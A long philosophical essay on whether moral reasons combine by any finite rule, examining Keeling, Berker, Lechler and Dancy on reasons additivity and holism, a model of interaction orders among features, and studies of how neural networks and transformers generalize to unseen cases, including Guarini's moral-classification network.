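Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021) describes a case in which adding up the obvious reasons gives the wrong verdict, whatever weights we give them. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that could destroy all life on Earth. Both switches are up, and the bomb will explode only if they end up in different positions. Two villains, who know nothing of each other, each plan to flip one of the switches at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. If both do, the switches will match and the bomb won't explode.

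In Keeling's version of the additive model, a factor has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and we multiply that value by the factor's weight. If the two villains' successes have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂ when both succeed and −(*w*₁ + *w*₂) when both fail. We shouldn't panic in either situation, so both totals would have to be negative, which is impossible because they have the same size and opposite signs.

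A defender of addition can answer that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the villains' movements matter only because of this. Keeling accepts that this answer is reasonable. Roger Crisp, who also defends constant reasons, thinks one aim of moral theory should be to find the reasons that do add up. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. He starts with things that are valuable in themselves, which may include freedom from pain.

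Keeling's main objection is that the model can't represent both of two more ordinary patterns. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to make an action right, and sometimes both are necessary. Suppose the factors have equal weights. When one is present and the other absent, they cancel out and the total is 0. Either factor is therefore enough if a total of 0 makes the action right, and both are necessary if it doesn't. Unequal weights don't help, because the heavier factor would then decide the verdict alone.

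Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids this problem. However, many real choices include a standing reason against acting, which makes both patterns possible. Suppose that the effort of helping a neighbour has a weight of −3, and that absent factors have no weight. Two reasons to help that weigh 2 each outweigh the effort only together, but if they weigh 4 each, either one is enough. The objection may therefore be less damaging to addition than Keeling believes.

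Reasons that don't combine by addition may still combine by another rule. For example, the rule "panic if exactly one villain gets through" is finite and has no exceptions, and anyone who knows it can work out the right verdict from the two facts. To support premise 4, the particularist has to claim that no finite rule of any kind combines reasons.

### Could there be no rule at all?

Some particularists do claim this. Margaret Little reserves the name "particularist" for those who deny that principles can capture either how features give rise to reasons or how reasons lead to verdicts. Dancy says it is "variability all the way down". Berker calls the denial of any finite rule for combining reasons *non-combinatorialism*. He argues that someone who accepts both this view and holism has no coherent idea of what a reason is.

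He begins with a comparison to Newtonian gravity, in which the force that one particle exerts on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the sum of these forces. If instead the force between two particles could vanish or reverse whenever a third was present, and no formula described how forces combine, it would be hard to say what it meant for one particle to pull another to the left. It couldn't mean that the second particle would move left if no other force were acting, or that it would move further right if the pull stopped, because the pull and the other forces might change in those situations. Nor could it mean that the pull adds something leftward to the total, because the total need not be a sum.

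Berker then tests four accounts of what a reason is. On the *isolation* account, a feature is a reason against an action if any action with that feature and no other relevant feature would be wrong. Suppose lying is a reason against some action. Then any action whose only relevant feature was that it was a lie would be wrong. This would be true whatever situation we started from, so lying would count against every action that involved it, which a holist can't accept.

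On the *removal* account, a reason in favour of an action is a feature whose removal would make the action less right. But in Dancy's example of helping a friend, the overall case for helping could get stronger if the friendship disappeared. Holists allow for such cases, so they can't identify a reason by the effect of removing it.

Dancy prefers to say that a reason makes an action right in some respect, or that it counts in favour of the action. Berker calls these the *right-making* and *favouring* accounts. They differ because a person can be moved to jump by a reason for jumping without first concluding that jumping would be right. Neither account conflicts with holism, but Berker argues that both make sense only if reasons for an action strengthen the total case for it and reasons against it weaken that case, a condition that many possible rules for combining reasons don't meet.

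Suppose that an action would break a promise, with a weight of *r*₁ = −2, and waste money, with a weight of *r*₂ = −1. Four of the rules that Berker considers give these totals:

| Rule | Waste only (*r*₁ = 0, *r*₂ = −1) | Broken promise and waste (*r*₁ = −2, *r*₂ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ + *r*₂ | −1 | −3 |
| *r*₁³ + *r*₂ | −1 | −9 |
| *r*₁² + *r*₂ | −1 | 3 |
| *r*₁ × *r*₂ | 0 | 2 |

Cubing gives the broken promise more weight, but it still counts against the action because the cube of a negative number is negative. Squaring turns −2 into 4, so breaking the promise makes the action better. If reasons combined this way, it would be very odd to call the broken promise a reason *against* the action. Under multiplication, two reasons against an action combine into a case for it, and the effect of each depends on whether the other counts for or against the action.

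Berker calls a rule *quasi-additive* if every reason makes a discernible contribution to the total, reasons in favour always raise it, and reasons against always lower it. For rules that give a smooth total, his more exact test is that increasing any *r* must never reduce *t*. Addition and cubing pass this test, while squaring and multiplication fail. Most possible rules are not quasi-additive, so Berker asks how particularists could know that the true rule is quasi-additive if nobody can write it down.

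They might answer that the true rule is a patchwork of quasi-additive rules, and that no finite statement describes which rule applies where. Berker replies that such a patchwork need not be quasi-additive. Subtracting 500 from every total would not change which action has the highest total. But suppose we subtract 500 only when *r*₁ is exactly 10. If *r*₂ is 5, the total is 14 when *r*₁ is 9, −485 when *r*₁ is 10, and 16 when *r*₁ is 11. Slightly strengthening a reason in favour of the action, from 9 to 10, makes the total negative. When *r*₁ is 10, the rule gives the same result as multiplying *r*₁ by −49.

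Particularists could also say that quasi-additivity is true by definition, because part of what we mean by a reason for an action is that it strengthens the case for that action. Berker doubts this. He asks why, if the meanings of words can establish such a demanding restriction, they couldn't also establish others, until the rule became finite. He compares the particularist to someone who says that an endless decimal has no finite formula, but that a 1 never directly follows a 0 in it.

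### Direction without a formula

In *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, Lechler (2012) replies that some patchworks are harmless. Suppose reasons simply add up in some situations, while in others the reasons against an action count double. If a reason of weight 3 favours an action and a reason of weight 2 opposes it, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 in the first kind of situation and 3 − 4 = −1 in the second. The verdict changes, although the first reason still favours the action and the second still opposes it. There might also be no finite way to state when the doubling applies.

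The example must assume that strengthening the reason in favour doesn't trigger the doubling. Otherwise, raising that reason from 3 to 4 could lower the total from 3 − 2 = 1 to 4 − 4 = 0, and the rule would fail Berker's more exact test. But a rule can be irregular and still never move the total in the wrong direction. Nobody has an exact formula for a child's height on each birthday, yet we know that a healthy child doesn't shrink between her fifth birthday and her tenth. Similarly, a particularist could know that reasons keep their direction without knowing exactly how they combine. Berker's comparison with the endless decimal makes such knowledge seem stranger than it is.

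Lechler also questions whether particularists need to know that the complete rule is quasi-additive. Perhaps it is enough that nothing in their view rules this out, or that reasons have combined in a quasi-additive way in every situation they have considered. The appeal to past situations is reasonable, but awkward for anyone who wants to use particularism to support premise 4. It extends a pattern from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, which is the kind of learning that premise 4 is supposed to rule out.

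Dancy seems to reject quasi-additivity outright. He compares reasons to rats, because two rats that are supposedly on the same side may fight each other. He illustrates this with a joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. If you have to finish your meal, the small portions make the restaurant less bad. Lechler finds the example unconvincing, because small portions of terrible food don't seem to count against going there at all.

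She suggests a better one. Suppose you are thinking of going to a bar. It has live music, which counts 3 in favour, but the musicians are bad, which counts 6 against, so the total is −3. Then you learn that they play folk music. You dislike folk music a little, which counts 1 against, but you mind bad playing less in folk music, so the weight of the bad playing falls from 6 to 3. The new total is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so you are less reluctant to go, even though you have learned of a further reason against going.

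Lechler separates the folk music's direct contribution from its indirect one. The direct contribution is −1, which matches its direction as a reason. The indirect contribution, as an attenuator of another reason, is 3. She thinks that a coherent idea of a reason requires only that a reason's direct contribution match its direction. If so, Dancy can accept everything that Berker's requirement was meant to protect.

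This seems right about the bar, but it also shows that Dancy and Berker describe different processes. Berker's function takes the final weights as given and combines them. According to Lechler, Dancy thinks of a person taking in one consideration at a time and revising the weights of earlier ones as she goes, so she never adds them up in a separate step. But the final weights in the bar example still add up to the right total, and all the irregularity is in how those weights arose.

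### Consequences for premise 4

If Berker is right, a particularist has to give something up, and she could do so by accepting that a finite rule takes us from reasons to verdicts. One of the three requirements of composition would then be met, and premise 4 would depend entirely on whether a finite rule determines the reasons themselves. Berker doubts that many particularists would accept a rule from reasons to verdicts. They would have to join debates such as whether the best action is the only right one, which are part of the search for principles that they regard as misguided.

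Or she could stop talking about separate reasons and say that the features of a whole situation determine what is right, without any finite rule. Berker thinks this is closer to the spirit of particularism. It would also support premise 4 directly, since there would be no contributions to learn and combine. But she could no longer argue for this view from holism about reasons. The stolen book and the forced promise are examples of features that stop being reasons, so they can't support a view that doesn't include reasons at all. Berker suspects that if this view were true, nobody could establish it.

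If Lechler is right instead, the particularist can keep both claims, but the rule for combining reasons fails only in a limited range of cases. Suppose the reasons against an action sometimes count double, and no finite rule describes when. Suppose also that the reasons in favour together weigh 5, and that doing nothing has a total of 0. If the reasons against weigh 2, the action is right whether or not they count double, because 5 − 2 and 5 − 4 are both positive. If they weigh 6, it is wrong either way. If they weigh 3, the total is 2 without doubling and −1 with it, so the verdict depends on whether they count double. In general, the doubling matters only when the reasons in favour weigh between one and two times as much as the reasons against. A learner could judge all other cases correctly without knowing when the doubling applies.

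A larger multiplier would widen this range. If reasons against an action might count a hundred times as much in some situations, they could outweigh even a very strong case for it. If a reason's influence could vary without limit, we could be sure of the verdict only when every reason pointed the same way. This kind of combination is coherent, because a reason against an action always counts against it. But it is not compositional, since nobody could calculate the verdict from the reasons and their ordinary weights when the reasons conflict.

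However, instead of saying that a reason of weight 2 counts double in such a case, we can say that its weight there is 4 and then add as usual. This moves the irregularity from the rule for combining reasons to the weights themselves. Berker attributes this view to Ross, who was not a holist about the direction of reasons. So someone who rejects holism completely could still doubt that a finite rule gives the right verdict when reasons conflict. To support that doubt, she would need to show that the weights follow no learnable pattern, and examples of reasons that reverse or disappear don't establish this.

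## When do simple cases settle complicated ones?

Simple cases settle a complicated one if combining their features has no new effect. This holds even if a feature reverses its valence, as long as some simple case contains the condition that reverses it. The difficulty comes from effects that require more features together than any simple case contains.

Philosophers often judge a simple invented case and carry the verdict over to a complicated real one. The best-known example is Judith Thomson's, which Smith (2002) retells in *Analogy in moral deliberation*. Music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your circulation to that of an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney condition, because only you have the right blood type. He will recover in nine months, but he will die if you disconnect yourself now. If a person's right to life always outweighs your right to decide what happens to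 your body, you have to stay connected. Thomson expects readers to find this conclusion outrageous, and then to doubt the same argument when someone uses it to show that abortion is always wrong.

Some critics reply that a pregnancy, unlike the kidnapping, may result from the woman's own voluntary action. They and Thomson disagree about whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, but both sides assume that if the cases are alike in those ways, the verdict about the kidnapping also applies to the pregnancy.

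### Dancy's objection

Dancy questioned that assumption in a 1985 paper, *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*. One of his examples concerns the Elgin Marbles, the ancient Greek sculptures that Britain holds and Greece wants back. Suppose a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and keeps the money. When the orphan grows up and asks for the property, the collector seems to have some obligation to return it. So perhaps Britain ought to return the Marbles.

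Dancy accepts that this is a reasonable way to think, but argues that generalists can't explain why. The real case has many features that the orphan's story lacks, and any of them might stop the shared features from counting as they do in the story. It doesn't help to say that a certain combination of features always creates an obligation. To apply that to the Marbles, we would have to know that their case contains this combination and nothing else that matters. But then we would already know what to think about the Marbles, without needing the orphan's story.

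Dancy thinks a story can show that a feature is able to matter, and so may matter in the real case. "No more can be expected", he concludes. He sees a moral principle as a reminder of the importance a feature can have, and an experienced person's principles as a kind of checklist. Kuusela's *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles* discusses Rebecca Stangl's objection that almost anything can matter in the right circumstances. Folding one's hands three times in an hour could be an act of bravery, for example. A checklist of everything that can matter would be too long to use, and knowing that a feature can count in favour of an action may give very little reason to think it does so in the real case.

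In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Jackson (2016) argues that stories teach people more than a checklist would. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and sends her husband Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan then tells David about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David demands that the rich man be punished, and Nathan answers, "You are the man!" David already knew that he was powerful and Uriah was vulnerable, since he had relied on both facts. According to Jackson, Nathan's story gave David a new way to organise the features he knew, as a theft by the rich from the poor, rather than pointing out a feature he had missed.

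Jackson adds an example about a twelve-year-old boy whose grandfather has cancer and decides to stop chemotherapy. The boy thinks of the illness as a battle, so stopping looks to him like cowardice. His parents tell him stories in which death is an uncertain moment in a journey, and he can then see the decision differently. He still has to work out which description fits his grandfather better.

This is compatible with holism, because the stories supply possible descriptions and leave the verdict open. But for the same reason, it gives no more assurance than Dancy does that a verdict will carry over. A simpler explanation of David's change of heart is also available: he judged the rich man fairly because he had nothing to lose by it. Smith quotes Eric Wiland's view that analogies help us get past self-interest and lack of empathy. Smith adds that people can learn even from a bad analogy,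 because explaining why it fails requires them to say which differences matter.

Dancy's argument about the Marbles assumes that we can rule out interference from other features only by judging the real case. But if we knew that features interact only in small groups, we could rule out much of the interference without judging the case.

### Scores and interactions

Suppose that every case has a *verdict score*, which is positive if the action is right and negative if it is wrong. Each feature has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. We can then write the score as a sum, with one term for each set of features. For two features *x* and *y*,

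score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *w*₁₂*xy*.

The last term makes a difference only when both features are present, since otherwise the product *xy* is 0. The number of features in a term is its *interaction order*, so *w*₁₂*xy* has order 2. Writing scores this way assumes nothing about morality, because two features give four possible cases and four weights, so some choice of weights will fit any four scores. The same is true for any number of features. Contrast arguments of the kind Kagan criticised in effect assume that every weight above order 1 is zero.

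A learner can find the weights by starting with the simplest case. If neither feature is present, the score is *w*₀. If only *x* is present, the score is *w*₀ + *w*₁, and subtracting *w*₀ gives *w*₁. She can find *w*₂ the same way, and then *w*₁₂ from the case with both features. In general, the cases with at most *k* features present fix every term of order *k* or lower. They give no information about higher-order terms, which are all zero in these cases because at least one of each term's features is absent.

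### Two versions of the borrowed book

Here are two possible scoring rules for Dancy's borrowed book, with invented numbers:

*g* = 3*b* − 5*bs* + *m*

*f* = 3*b* − 3*bs* + 4*bsq*

In both rules, *b* means that a woman borrowed the book from a friend, and *s* means that the friend had stolen it. The first rule scores giving the book to the friend, and *m* means that he misses it. She might have found the book instead of borrowing it, so *m* can count even when *b* is false. The second rule scores returning the book to its lender, which gets 0 if she never borrowed it. In this rule, *q* means that returning the book to the lender is the only way to get it to its owner, perhaps because only the lender remembers which library he took it from.

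Suppose a learner knows the scores of all the cases with at most two features, and assumes that there are no third-order terms.

| Features present | Score under *g* (third feature *m*) | Score under *f* (third feature *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 3 | 3 |
| *s* | 0 | 0 |
| Third feature | 1 | 0 |
| *b* and *s* | −2 | 0 |
| *b* and third feature | 4 | 3 |
| *s* and third feature | 1 | 0 |
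| All three: prediction | −1 | 0 |
| All three: true score | −1 | 4 |

Under *g*, the borrowing adds 3 if the friend owned the book. If he stole it, the borrowing adds 3 − 5 = −2, so its valence reverses. The learner can see this in the simple cases. The borrowing scores 3 alone and the theft scores 0 alone, but together they score −2, so their second-order term must be −5. Each of the other pairs scores the sum of its parts. She therefore predicts 3 − 5 + 1 = −1 for the case with all three features, which is correct.

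Under *f*, the theft only cancels the reason that borrowing gives to return the book, as in Dancy's own version of the example. The learner finds a weight of 3 for *b* and −3 for *bs*, and *q* makes no difference in any case she has seen. For a case with all three features, she therefore predicts a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and sees no reason to return the book. The true score is 3 − 3 + 4 = 4, which means there is a strong reason to return it.

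Under *f*, the learner can't work out the complicated case from the simple ones because it involves a new third-order interaction, even though the borrowing never counts against returning the book. The change of valence under *g* is more dramatic, but it doesn't stop her from generalizing because she already saw it in a simple case. Both rules fit holism, so we can't tell from holism alone which kind of rule morality follows.

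An atomist might say that *f* only looks complicated because we describe the cases with the wrong features. If the last weight were 3 instead of 4, the score would be 3 whenever returning the book gets it to its owner, and 0 otherwise. A learner who used that one feature would need no interactions. She would still have to work out whether the book will reach its owner, which depends on *b*, *s* and *q* together, but this is a factual question that she may be able to answer without having seen a similar moral case. So the interaction order depends on how we describe the cases, and some high-order interactions may come from how the world works rather than from morality.

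### How many simple cases are enough?

With 20 moral features, there is one constant term, 20 terms for single features and 190 for pairs, making 211 terms up to second order. Adding the 1,140 groups of three brings the total to 1,351, while terms of every order would number 1,048,576. If features never interacted in groups larger than three, 1,351 simple cases would settle all 1,048,576. A learner would have to learn every case separately if features interacted in groups of every size and the weights followed no pattern.

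Even without high-order interactions, small mistakes about simple cases can add up. Suppose a learner knows the cases with at most two of the 20 features and wants to predict the case with all 20. She adds each single feature's score once and subtracts it once for each of the 19 pairs that contain the feature, so overall she multiplies it by −18. If she overestimates all 20 of these scores by 0.1, her prediction will be too low by 20 × 18 × 0.1 = 36. Going from two features to three is much safer, because she then multiplies each single score by only −1.

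### Parity

In Keeling's example of the two villains and the bomb, we ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. This is a small instance of *parity*, which depends only on whether the number of features present is odd or even. If odd cases score 1 and even cases 0, the formula for three features is

*p* = *x* + *y* + *z* − 2*xy* − 2*xz* − 2*yz* + 4*xyz*.

A learner who extrapolates from cases with at most two features would predict a score of 3 − 6 = −3 when all three features are present, but the true score is 1. The weight on an interaction doubles in size with each feature added to it. With 20 features, the weight on the interaction of all 20 is −524,288, so a learner who knew every other weight would predict 524,288 for the case with all 20 features, where the true score is 0.

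Parity is the worst case for learning from simple cases because adding or removing any single feature reverses the answer, so the cases most similar to a new one all have the opposite answer. Morality is surely not like this in general, since most facts about an action can change without affecting whether it is right. But a rule with this property can still be very simple, since even a child could apply the parity rule by counting.

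### What neural networks do with unseen cases

When simple cases leave the high-order terms open, a learner has to fill them in. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied how neural networks do this. They trained networks on all the inputs of some kinds and none of others, so that many different rules fitted the training data perfectly. The networks tended to learn the rule with the least weight on high-order terms. Abbe and colleagues proved this for several simple kinds of network and observed it in experiments with transformers that read the whole input at once.

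One of the paper's examples is a majority vote among three people. In the training data, the first two never both vote no. The lowest-order rule that fits this data agrees with the majority in every training case, but if the first two vote no and the third votes yes, it outputs yes.

Abbe and colleagues also proved that exactly one rule of order *r* or lower fits all the cases with at most *r* features present. For parity, that rule can be very inaccurate. With 15 features and training cases that contain at most six, its average squared error is more than nine million, although every right answer is either 1 or −1. In an experiment with 15-feature parity, a network relied more on low-order terms when the researchers limited its training to cases with fewer features.

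A learner with this preference would get the borrowed book right under *g* and wrong under *f*. The preference amounts to assuming that no new interactions will appear. That is a sensible guess when the data show none, but it isn't evidence that there are none.

The preference also has exceptions. Some other kinds of network, and networks trained in very large steps, kept part of the high-order term. A transformer that read its inputs in order, with no separate information about their positions, kept about half of it in two of the eight arrangements that Abbe and colleagues report. The preference could weaken or disappear when the input contained few irrelevant features.

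Simple cases can make complicated ones easier to learn from. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 30-feature parity, starting with cases that had at most one feature and allowing one more at each stage. The network learned the rule this way, but failed to learn it from up to 100,000 examples in no special order. However, the last stages included the most complicated cases with their answers, and nobody could supply such answers for contested moral questions.

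Language models seem to learn in a similar sequence when trained on ordinary text. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that the models first learn how small groups of words interact, and keep learning about larger groups after progress on the small ones levels off. The bias towards low-order interactions therefore doesn't stop a model from learning high-order ones if its training data contain them.

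More recent work has found ways to learn the right rule without seeing the missing cases. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two-feature parity but left out one of the four combinations. Standard transformers got every training case right and every case with the missing combination wrong. A network with a built-in mask that steered it towards the relevant interaction got all of them right. Putting the same hint into the network's starting weights didn't help, apparently because training erased it. A moral learner would similarly need to know in advance which features interact. Even that might not be enough, since a learner could know that *b*, *s* and *q* interact without knowing that the weight of their interaction is 4.

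In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict rows of cells that changed step by step. Each cell's next value was the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbours. Gray never told the networks what one of the eight possible patterns produced, but training corrected the mistakes that a wrong guess about it caused in later rows. After brief training, 8 of 80 networks had worked out the missing answer. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. Predicting from the most similar cases would always have given the wrong answer.

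For this to work in ethics, the answer to a hard case would have to affect the answers to settled ones, and sometimes it does. If a view about when a manager's hint counts as a threat implied that ordinary employment contracts are void, that would be a good reason to reject the view.

### Breaking a complicated case into steps

A learner can also avoid high-order interactions by working through a case in steps. To find the parity of 20 features, she can check them one at a time and track whether the count so far is odd or even. Each step then involves only the running answer and the next feature.

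*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper limit on the errors a transformer makes on new cases, under certain assumptions about its training. For parity, this limit grows exponentially with the number of features if the transformer answers immediately, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that transformers could find the parity of inputs twice as long as those in training when they wrote their steps in a suitable format, but not when they used a simpler one.

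The steps work because parity has a short rule. So does Horty's endless series of drugs and antidotes. If *d*₁ means that someone has taken the first drug, *d*₂ the second, and so on, the force of an object's looking red as evidence that it is red is

1 − *d*₁ + *d*₁*d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ + …

This sum has terms of every order. A learner who had seen only cases with at most two drugs, and assumed there were no higher-order terms, would predict 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for someone who had taken the first three, but the right answer is 0. A learner who noticed that each drug cancels the effect of the one before could write down all the remaining terms. New high-order interactions therefore prevent transfer only if simple cases don't reveal a rule that generates them.

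### Features and scores

The model uses a fixed list of features, but Dancy's worry about the Marbles was partly that a real case may contain features that no simple case does. A proof in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that a learner that always chooses the lowest-order rule ignores any feature that never varied in its training. If none of its cases involved theft, it would treat a stolen book like any other. The fixed list also can't represent what Jackson thinks David learned from Nathan, which was a different way to organise the right features he already had.

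The learner in the model also sees numerical scores, but people usually learn only whether an action is right or wrong. This matters even under *g*. Suppose the friend's missing the book weighs 3 instead of 1. Every verdict on a case with at most two features stays the same, but the total for all three features changes from −1 to 3 − 5 + 3 = 1, so giving him the book becomes right. Someone who knew only the simple verdicts couldn't tell which verdict was correct when all three features were present. She would also need to know how strong the reasons were, and anyone who thinks that some moral reasons can't be compared will doubt that such numbers exist.

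Within these limits, the model makes premise 4 more precise. For the premise to be true, hard moral cases must contain interactions that are missing from easy ones, and easy cases must not reveal a rule for working them out. Holism doesn't imply either condition, but tests of human judgment can measure the size of such interactions.

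## Could right and wrong be learnt if no finite rule sums them up?

People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to situations they have never met. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that nobody could do this if right acts followed no pattern. They are probably correct that morality has a pattern wherever people can apply these words competently. But that competence is clearest in ordinary cases, so it is weak evidence about hard ones.

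### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with an example of how non-moral facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

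People can respond to new facts like these without having studied every combination of them. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument that follows, in roughly these steps:

1. People learn the word "right" from finitely many cases and can apply it correctly to new ones.
2. The best explanation is that right acts share some pattern of non-moral features, which people pick up from the cases they learn from.
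3. Strong particularism denies that right acts share any such pattern.
4. So strong particularism is false.

*Shapelessness* is the claim that right acts have nothing non-moral in common. Tsu argues that anyone who thinks morality can't be codified must accept it. If right acts shared a non-moral feature, such as maximising happiness, we could state a principle linking that feature to rightness. Dancy denies that his own particularism amounts to shapelessness, so the argument may not affect every particularist. Shapelessness still matters for premise 4, because if moral verdicts followed no pattern, we could learn nothing about hard cases from easy ones.

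The pattern can be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Chess and tennis have a winner, tennis and catch need a ball, and catch and leapfrog are playground games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that all four games still share a pattern, since each has a winner, needs a ball or belongs in the playground. Tsu grants that this is less trivial than the list "chess, tennis, catch or leapfrog". We can't use the list to decide whether a fifth activity is a game. We can at least get an answer from the three features, although they would also make an election a game, since it has a winner.

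Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that words apply to things because of how those things are. If someone defends abortion but opposes infanticide, we expect her to explain the difference. If right acts shared no pattern at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

Tsu replies that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemical composition. This example helps particularists less than it seems to, because many pieces of the two minerals look alike, which is presumably why they share a name. Someone who had handled only jadeite and learnt to identify it by its chemistry would have no reason to call nephrite jade. If right acts came in two kinds that different, a person might learn one kind perfectly from easy cases and never recognise the other.

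### Learning without a shared feature

Step 2 assumes that a shared pattern best explains people's competence, but particularists have proposed other explanations. Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. Her results suggest that people learn a concept from its typical members and judge new things by their resemblance to these *prototypes*. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, adds that a pattern all birds share equally wouldn't explain why some birds are more typical than others.

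However, a concept can have prototypes and still be codifiable. Suppose that wrong acts typically cause pain, deceive someone, break a promise, involve force and take someone's property, and that an act is wrong exactly when it has at least three of these features. Real morality is surely not like this, but in this example wrongness has prototypes, since no single feature belongs to every wrong act and an act with all five is more typical than an act with three. It is also codifiable, because one sentence is enough to classify all 32 combinations of the five features.

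Jay Garfield objects that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. Nobody has stated one even for games. The objection is weak if people can follow patterns they can't state, as they do with grammar. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the pattern to be enormously complex, and they don't explain how people with limited minds could learn it from the examples they meet.

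The philosopher John McDowell, the usual source for shapelessness, thinks that competence with a moral concept may depend on sharing a way of life with the people who use it. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why they count as piety. McDowell's account explains why outsiders struggle, but the locals also learnt the concept from a limited number of examples, and his account doesn't explain what they picked up that lets them agree about the next case.

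### Is shapelessness special to morality?

The usual evidence for shapelessness is that we seem unable to describe everything a moral word covers without using moral words. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a person off a party's guest list by mistake, but it isn't cruel to cause pain by giving a spinal tap. It is hard to say what the first three acts have in common except that they are cruel.

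Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that many non-moral words are like this. It is just as hard to say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. Similarly, biologists classify body parts by structure, and a structure may develop normally even when the genes behind it change. Removing a gene may make no difference because other genes do the same job, but removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt development.

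Väyrynen concludes that shapelessness supports neither holism nor particularism. Someone could accept shapelessness and still believe in several principles, each linking a different non-moral feature to wrongness, other things being equal. Väyrynen also finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and says that for all he knows it could be true or false.

People learn to use "painful" reliably, so shapelessness doesn't by itself prevent learning. But a child learning that word can rely on her own experience of pain. If moral learners need a similar starting point, such as sympathy, then a learner given only neutral descriptions of actions might miss the pattern, however many cases she studied.

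### Guarini's network

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that even if people acquire moral concepts from instances, the instances need not be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. He suggests neural networks as a model. They learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce their errors, so nobody has to give them a moral rule. Similarly, in *Rules*, Paul Churchland compares moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. He argues that no living creature could search through a vast stock of rules for the relevant ones quickly enough to act on them.

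Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network that classified cases as permissible or impermissible. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most descriptions also included motives or consequences, drawn from six motives and eight consequences. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) gives examples in which killing to make money was impermissible, as was allowing someone to die out of revenge. Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent was permissible when it saved many innocent lives.

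The network received each case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as eight numbers. These numbers went to 24 *hidden units*, which lie between the input and the output. After each phrase, the network copied the hidden units' values into 24 memory units, which sent them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. So when "in self-defence" arrived, the network still had some information about "Jill kills Jack". A single output unit gave the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

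Guarini compared two ways of training such networks. In one, the target output stayed at 0 until the whole case had arrived. In the other, which he calls *subcase training*, the network also had to classify the case while it was still arriving. Some networks learnt only with subcase training, and the others always learnt faster with it. Guarini used it for the network discussed here, which he trained on 59 cases and tested on 267 others.

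Every case in the training set had at least one motive or consequence. When Guarini entered only "Jill kills Jack", the network still classified it as impermissible. He then replaced the killing with a code the network had never received, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this case as permissible.

Guarini's cases about burdens were modelled on Thomson's violinist. He trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible and killing someone as impermissible when either act brought freedom from an imposed burden. Each kind had four training cases and 33 test cases, and the network classified all of them as he intended.

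He also examined the hidden units. Their values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and he used a standard statistical method to find the directions in which the points vary most. Along the direction of greatest variation, the permissible cases lay on one side and the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and freedom from a burden moved it towards the permissible side.

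In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, avoiding nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this killing as impermissible, but the case was closer to the permissible cases by a measure of distance that accounts for the spread of each group. According to Guarini, the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, but the connections from there to the output give the killing more weight. He thinks this may resemble what happens when someone who opposes abortion after rape feels drawn to Thomson's argument.

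Guarini concludes that contributory principles describe this network better than the strongest forms of holism. If killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why killing and freedom from a burden each shifted the verdicts on other cases in a consistent direction. He also argues that if features had no tendencies outside particular cases, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and could never classify a new case. Dancy's default reasons avoid this problem because they give features a usual direction that a learner can apply to new cases.

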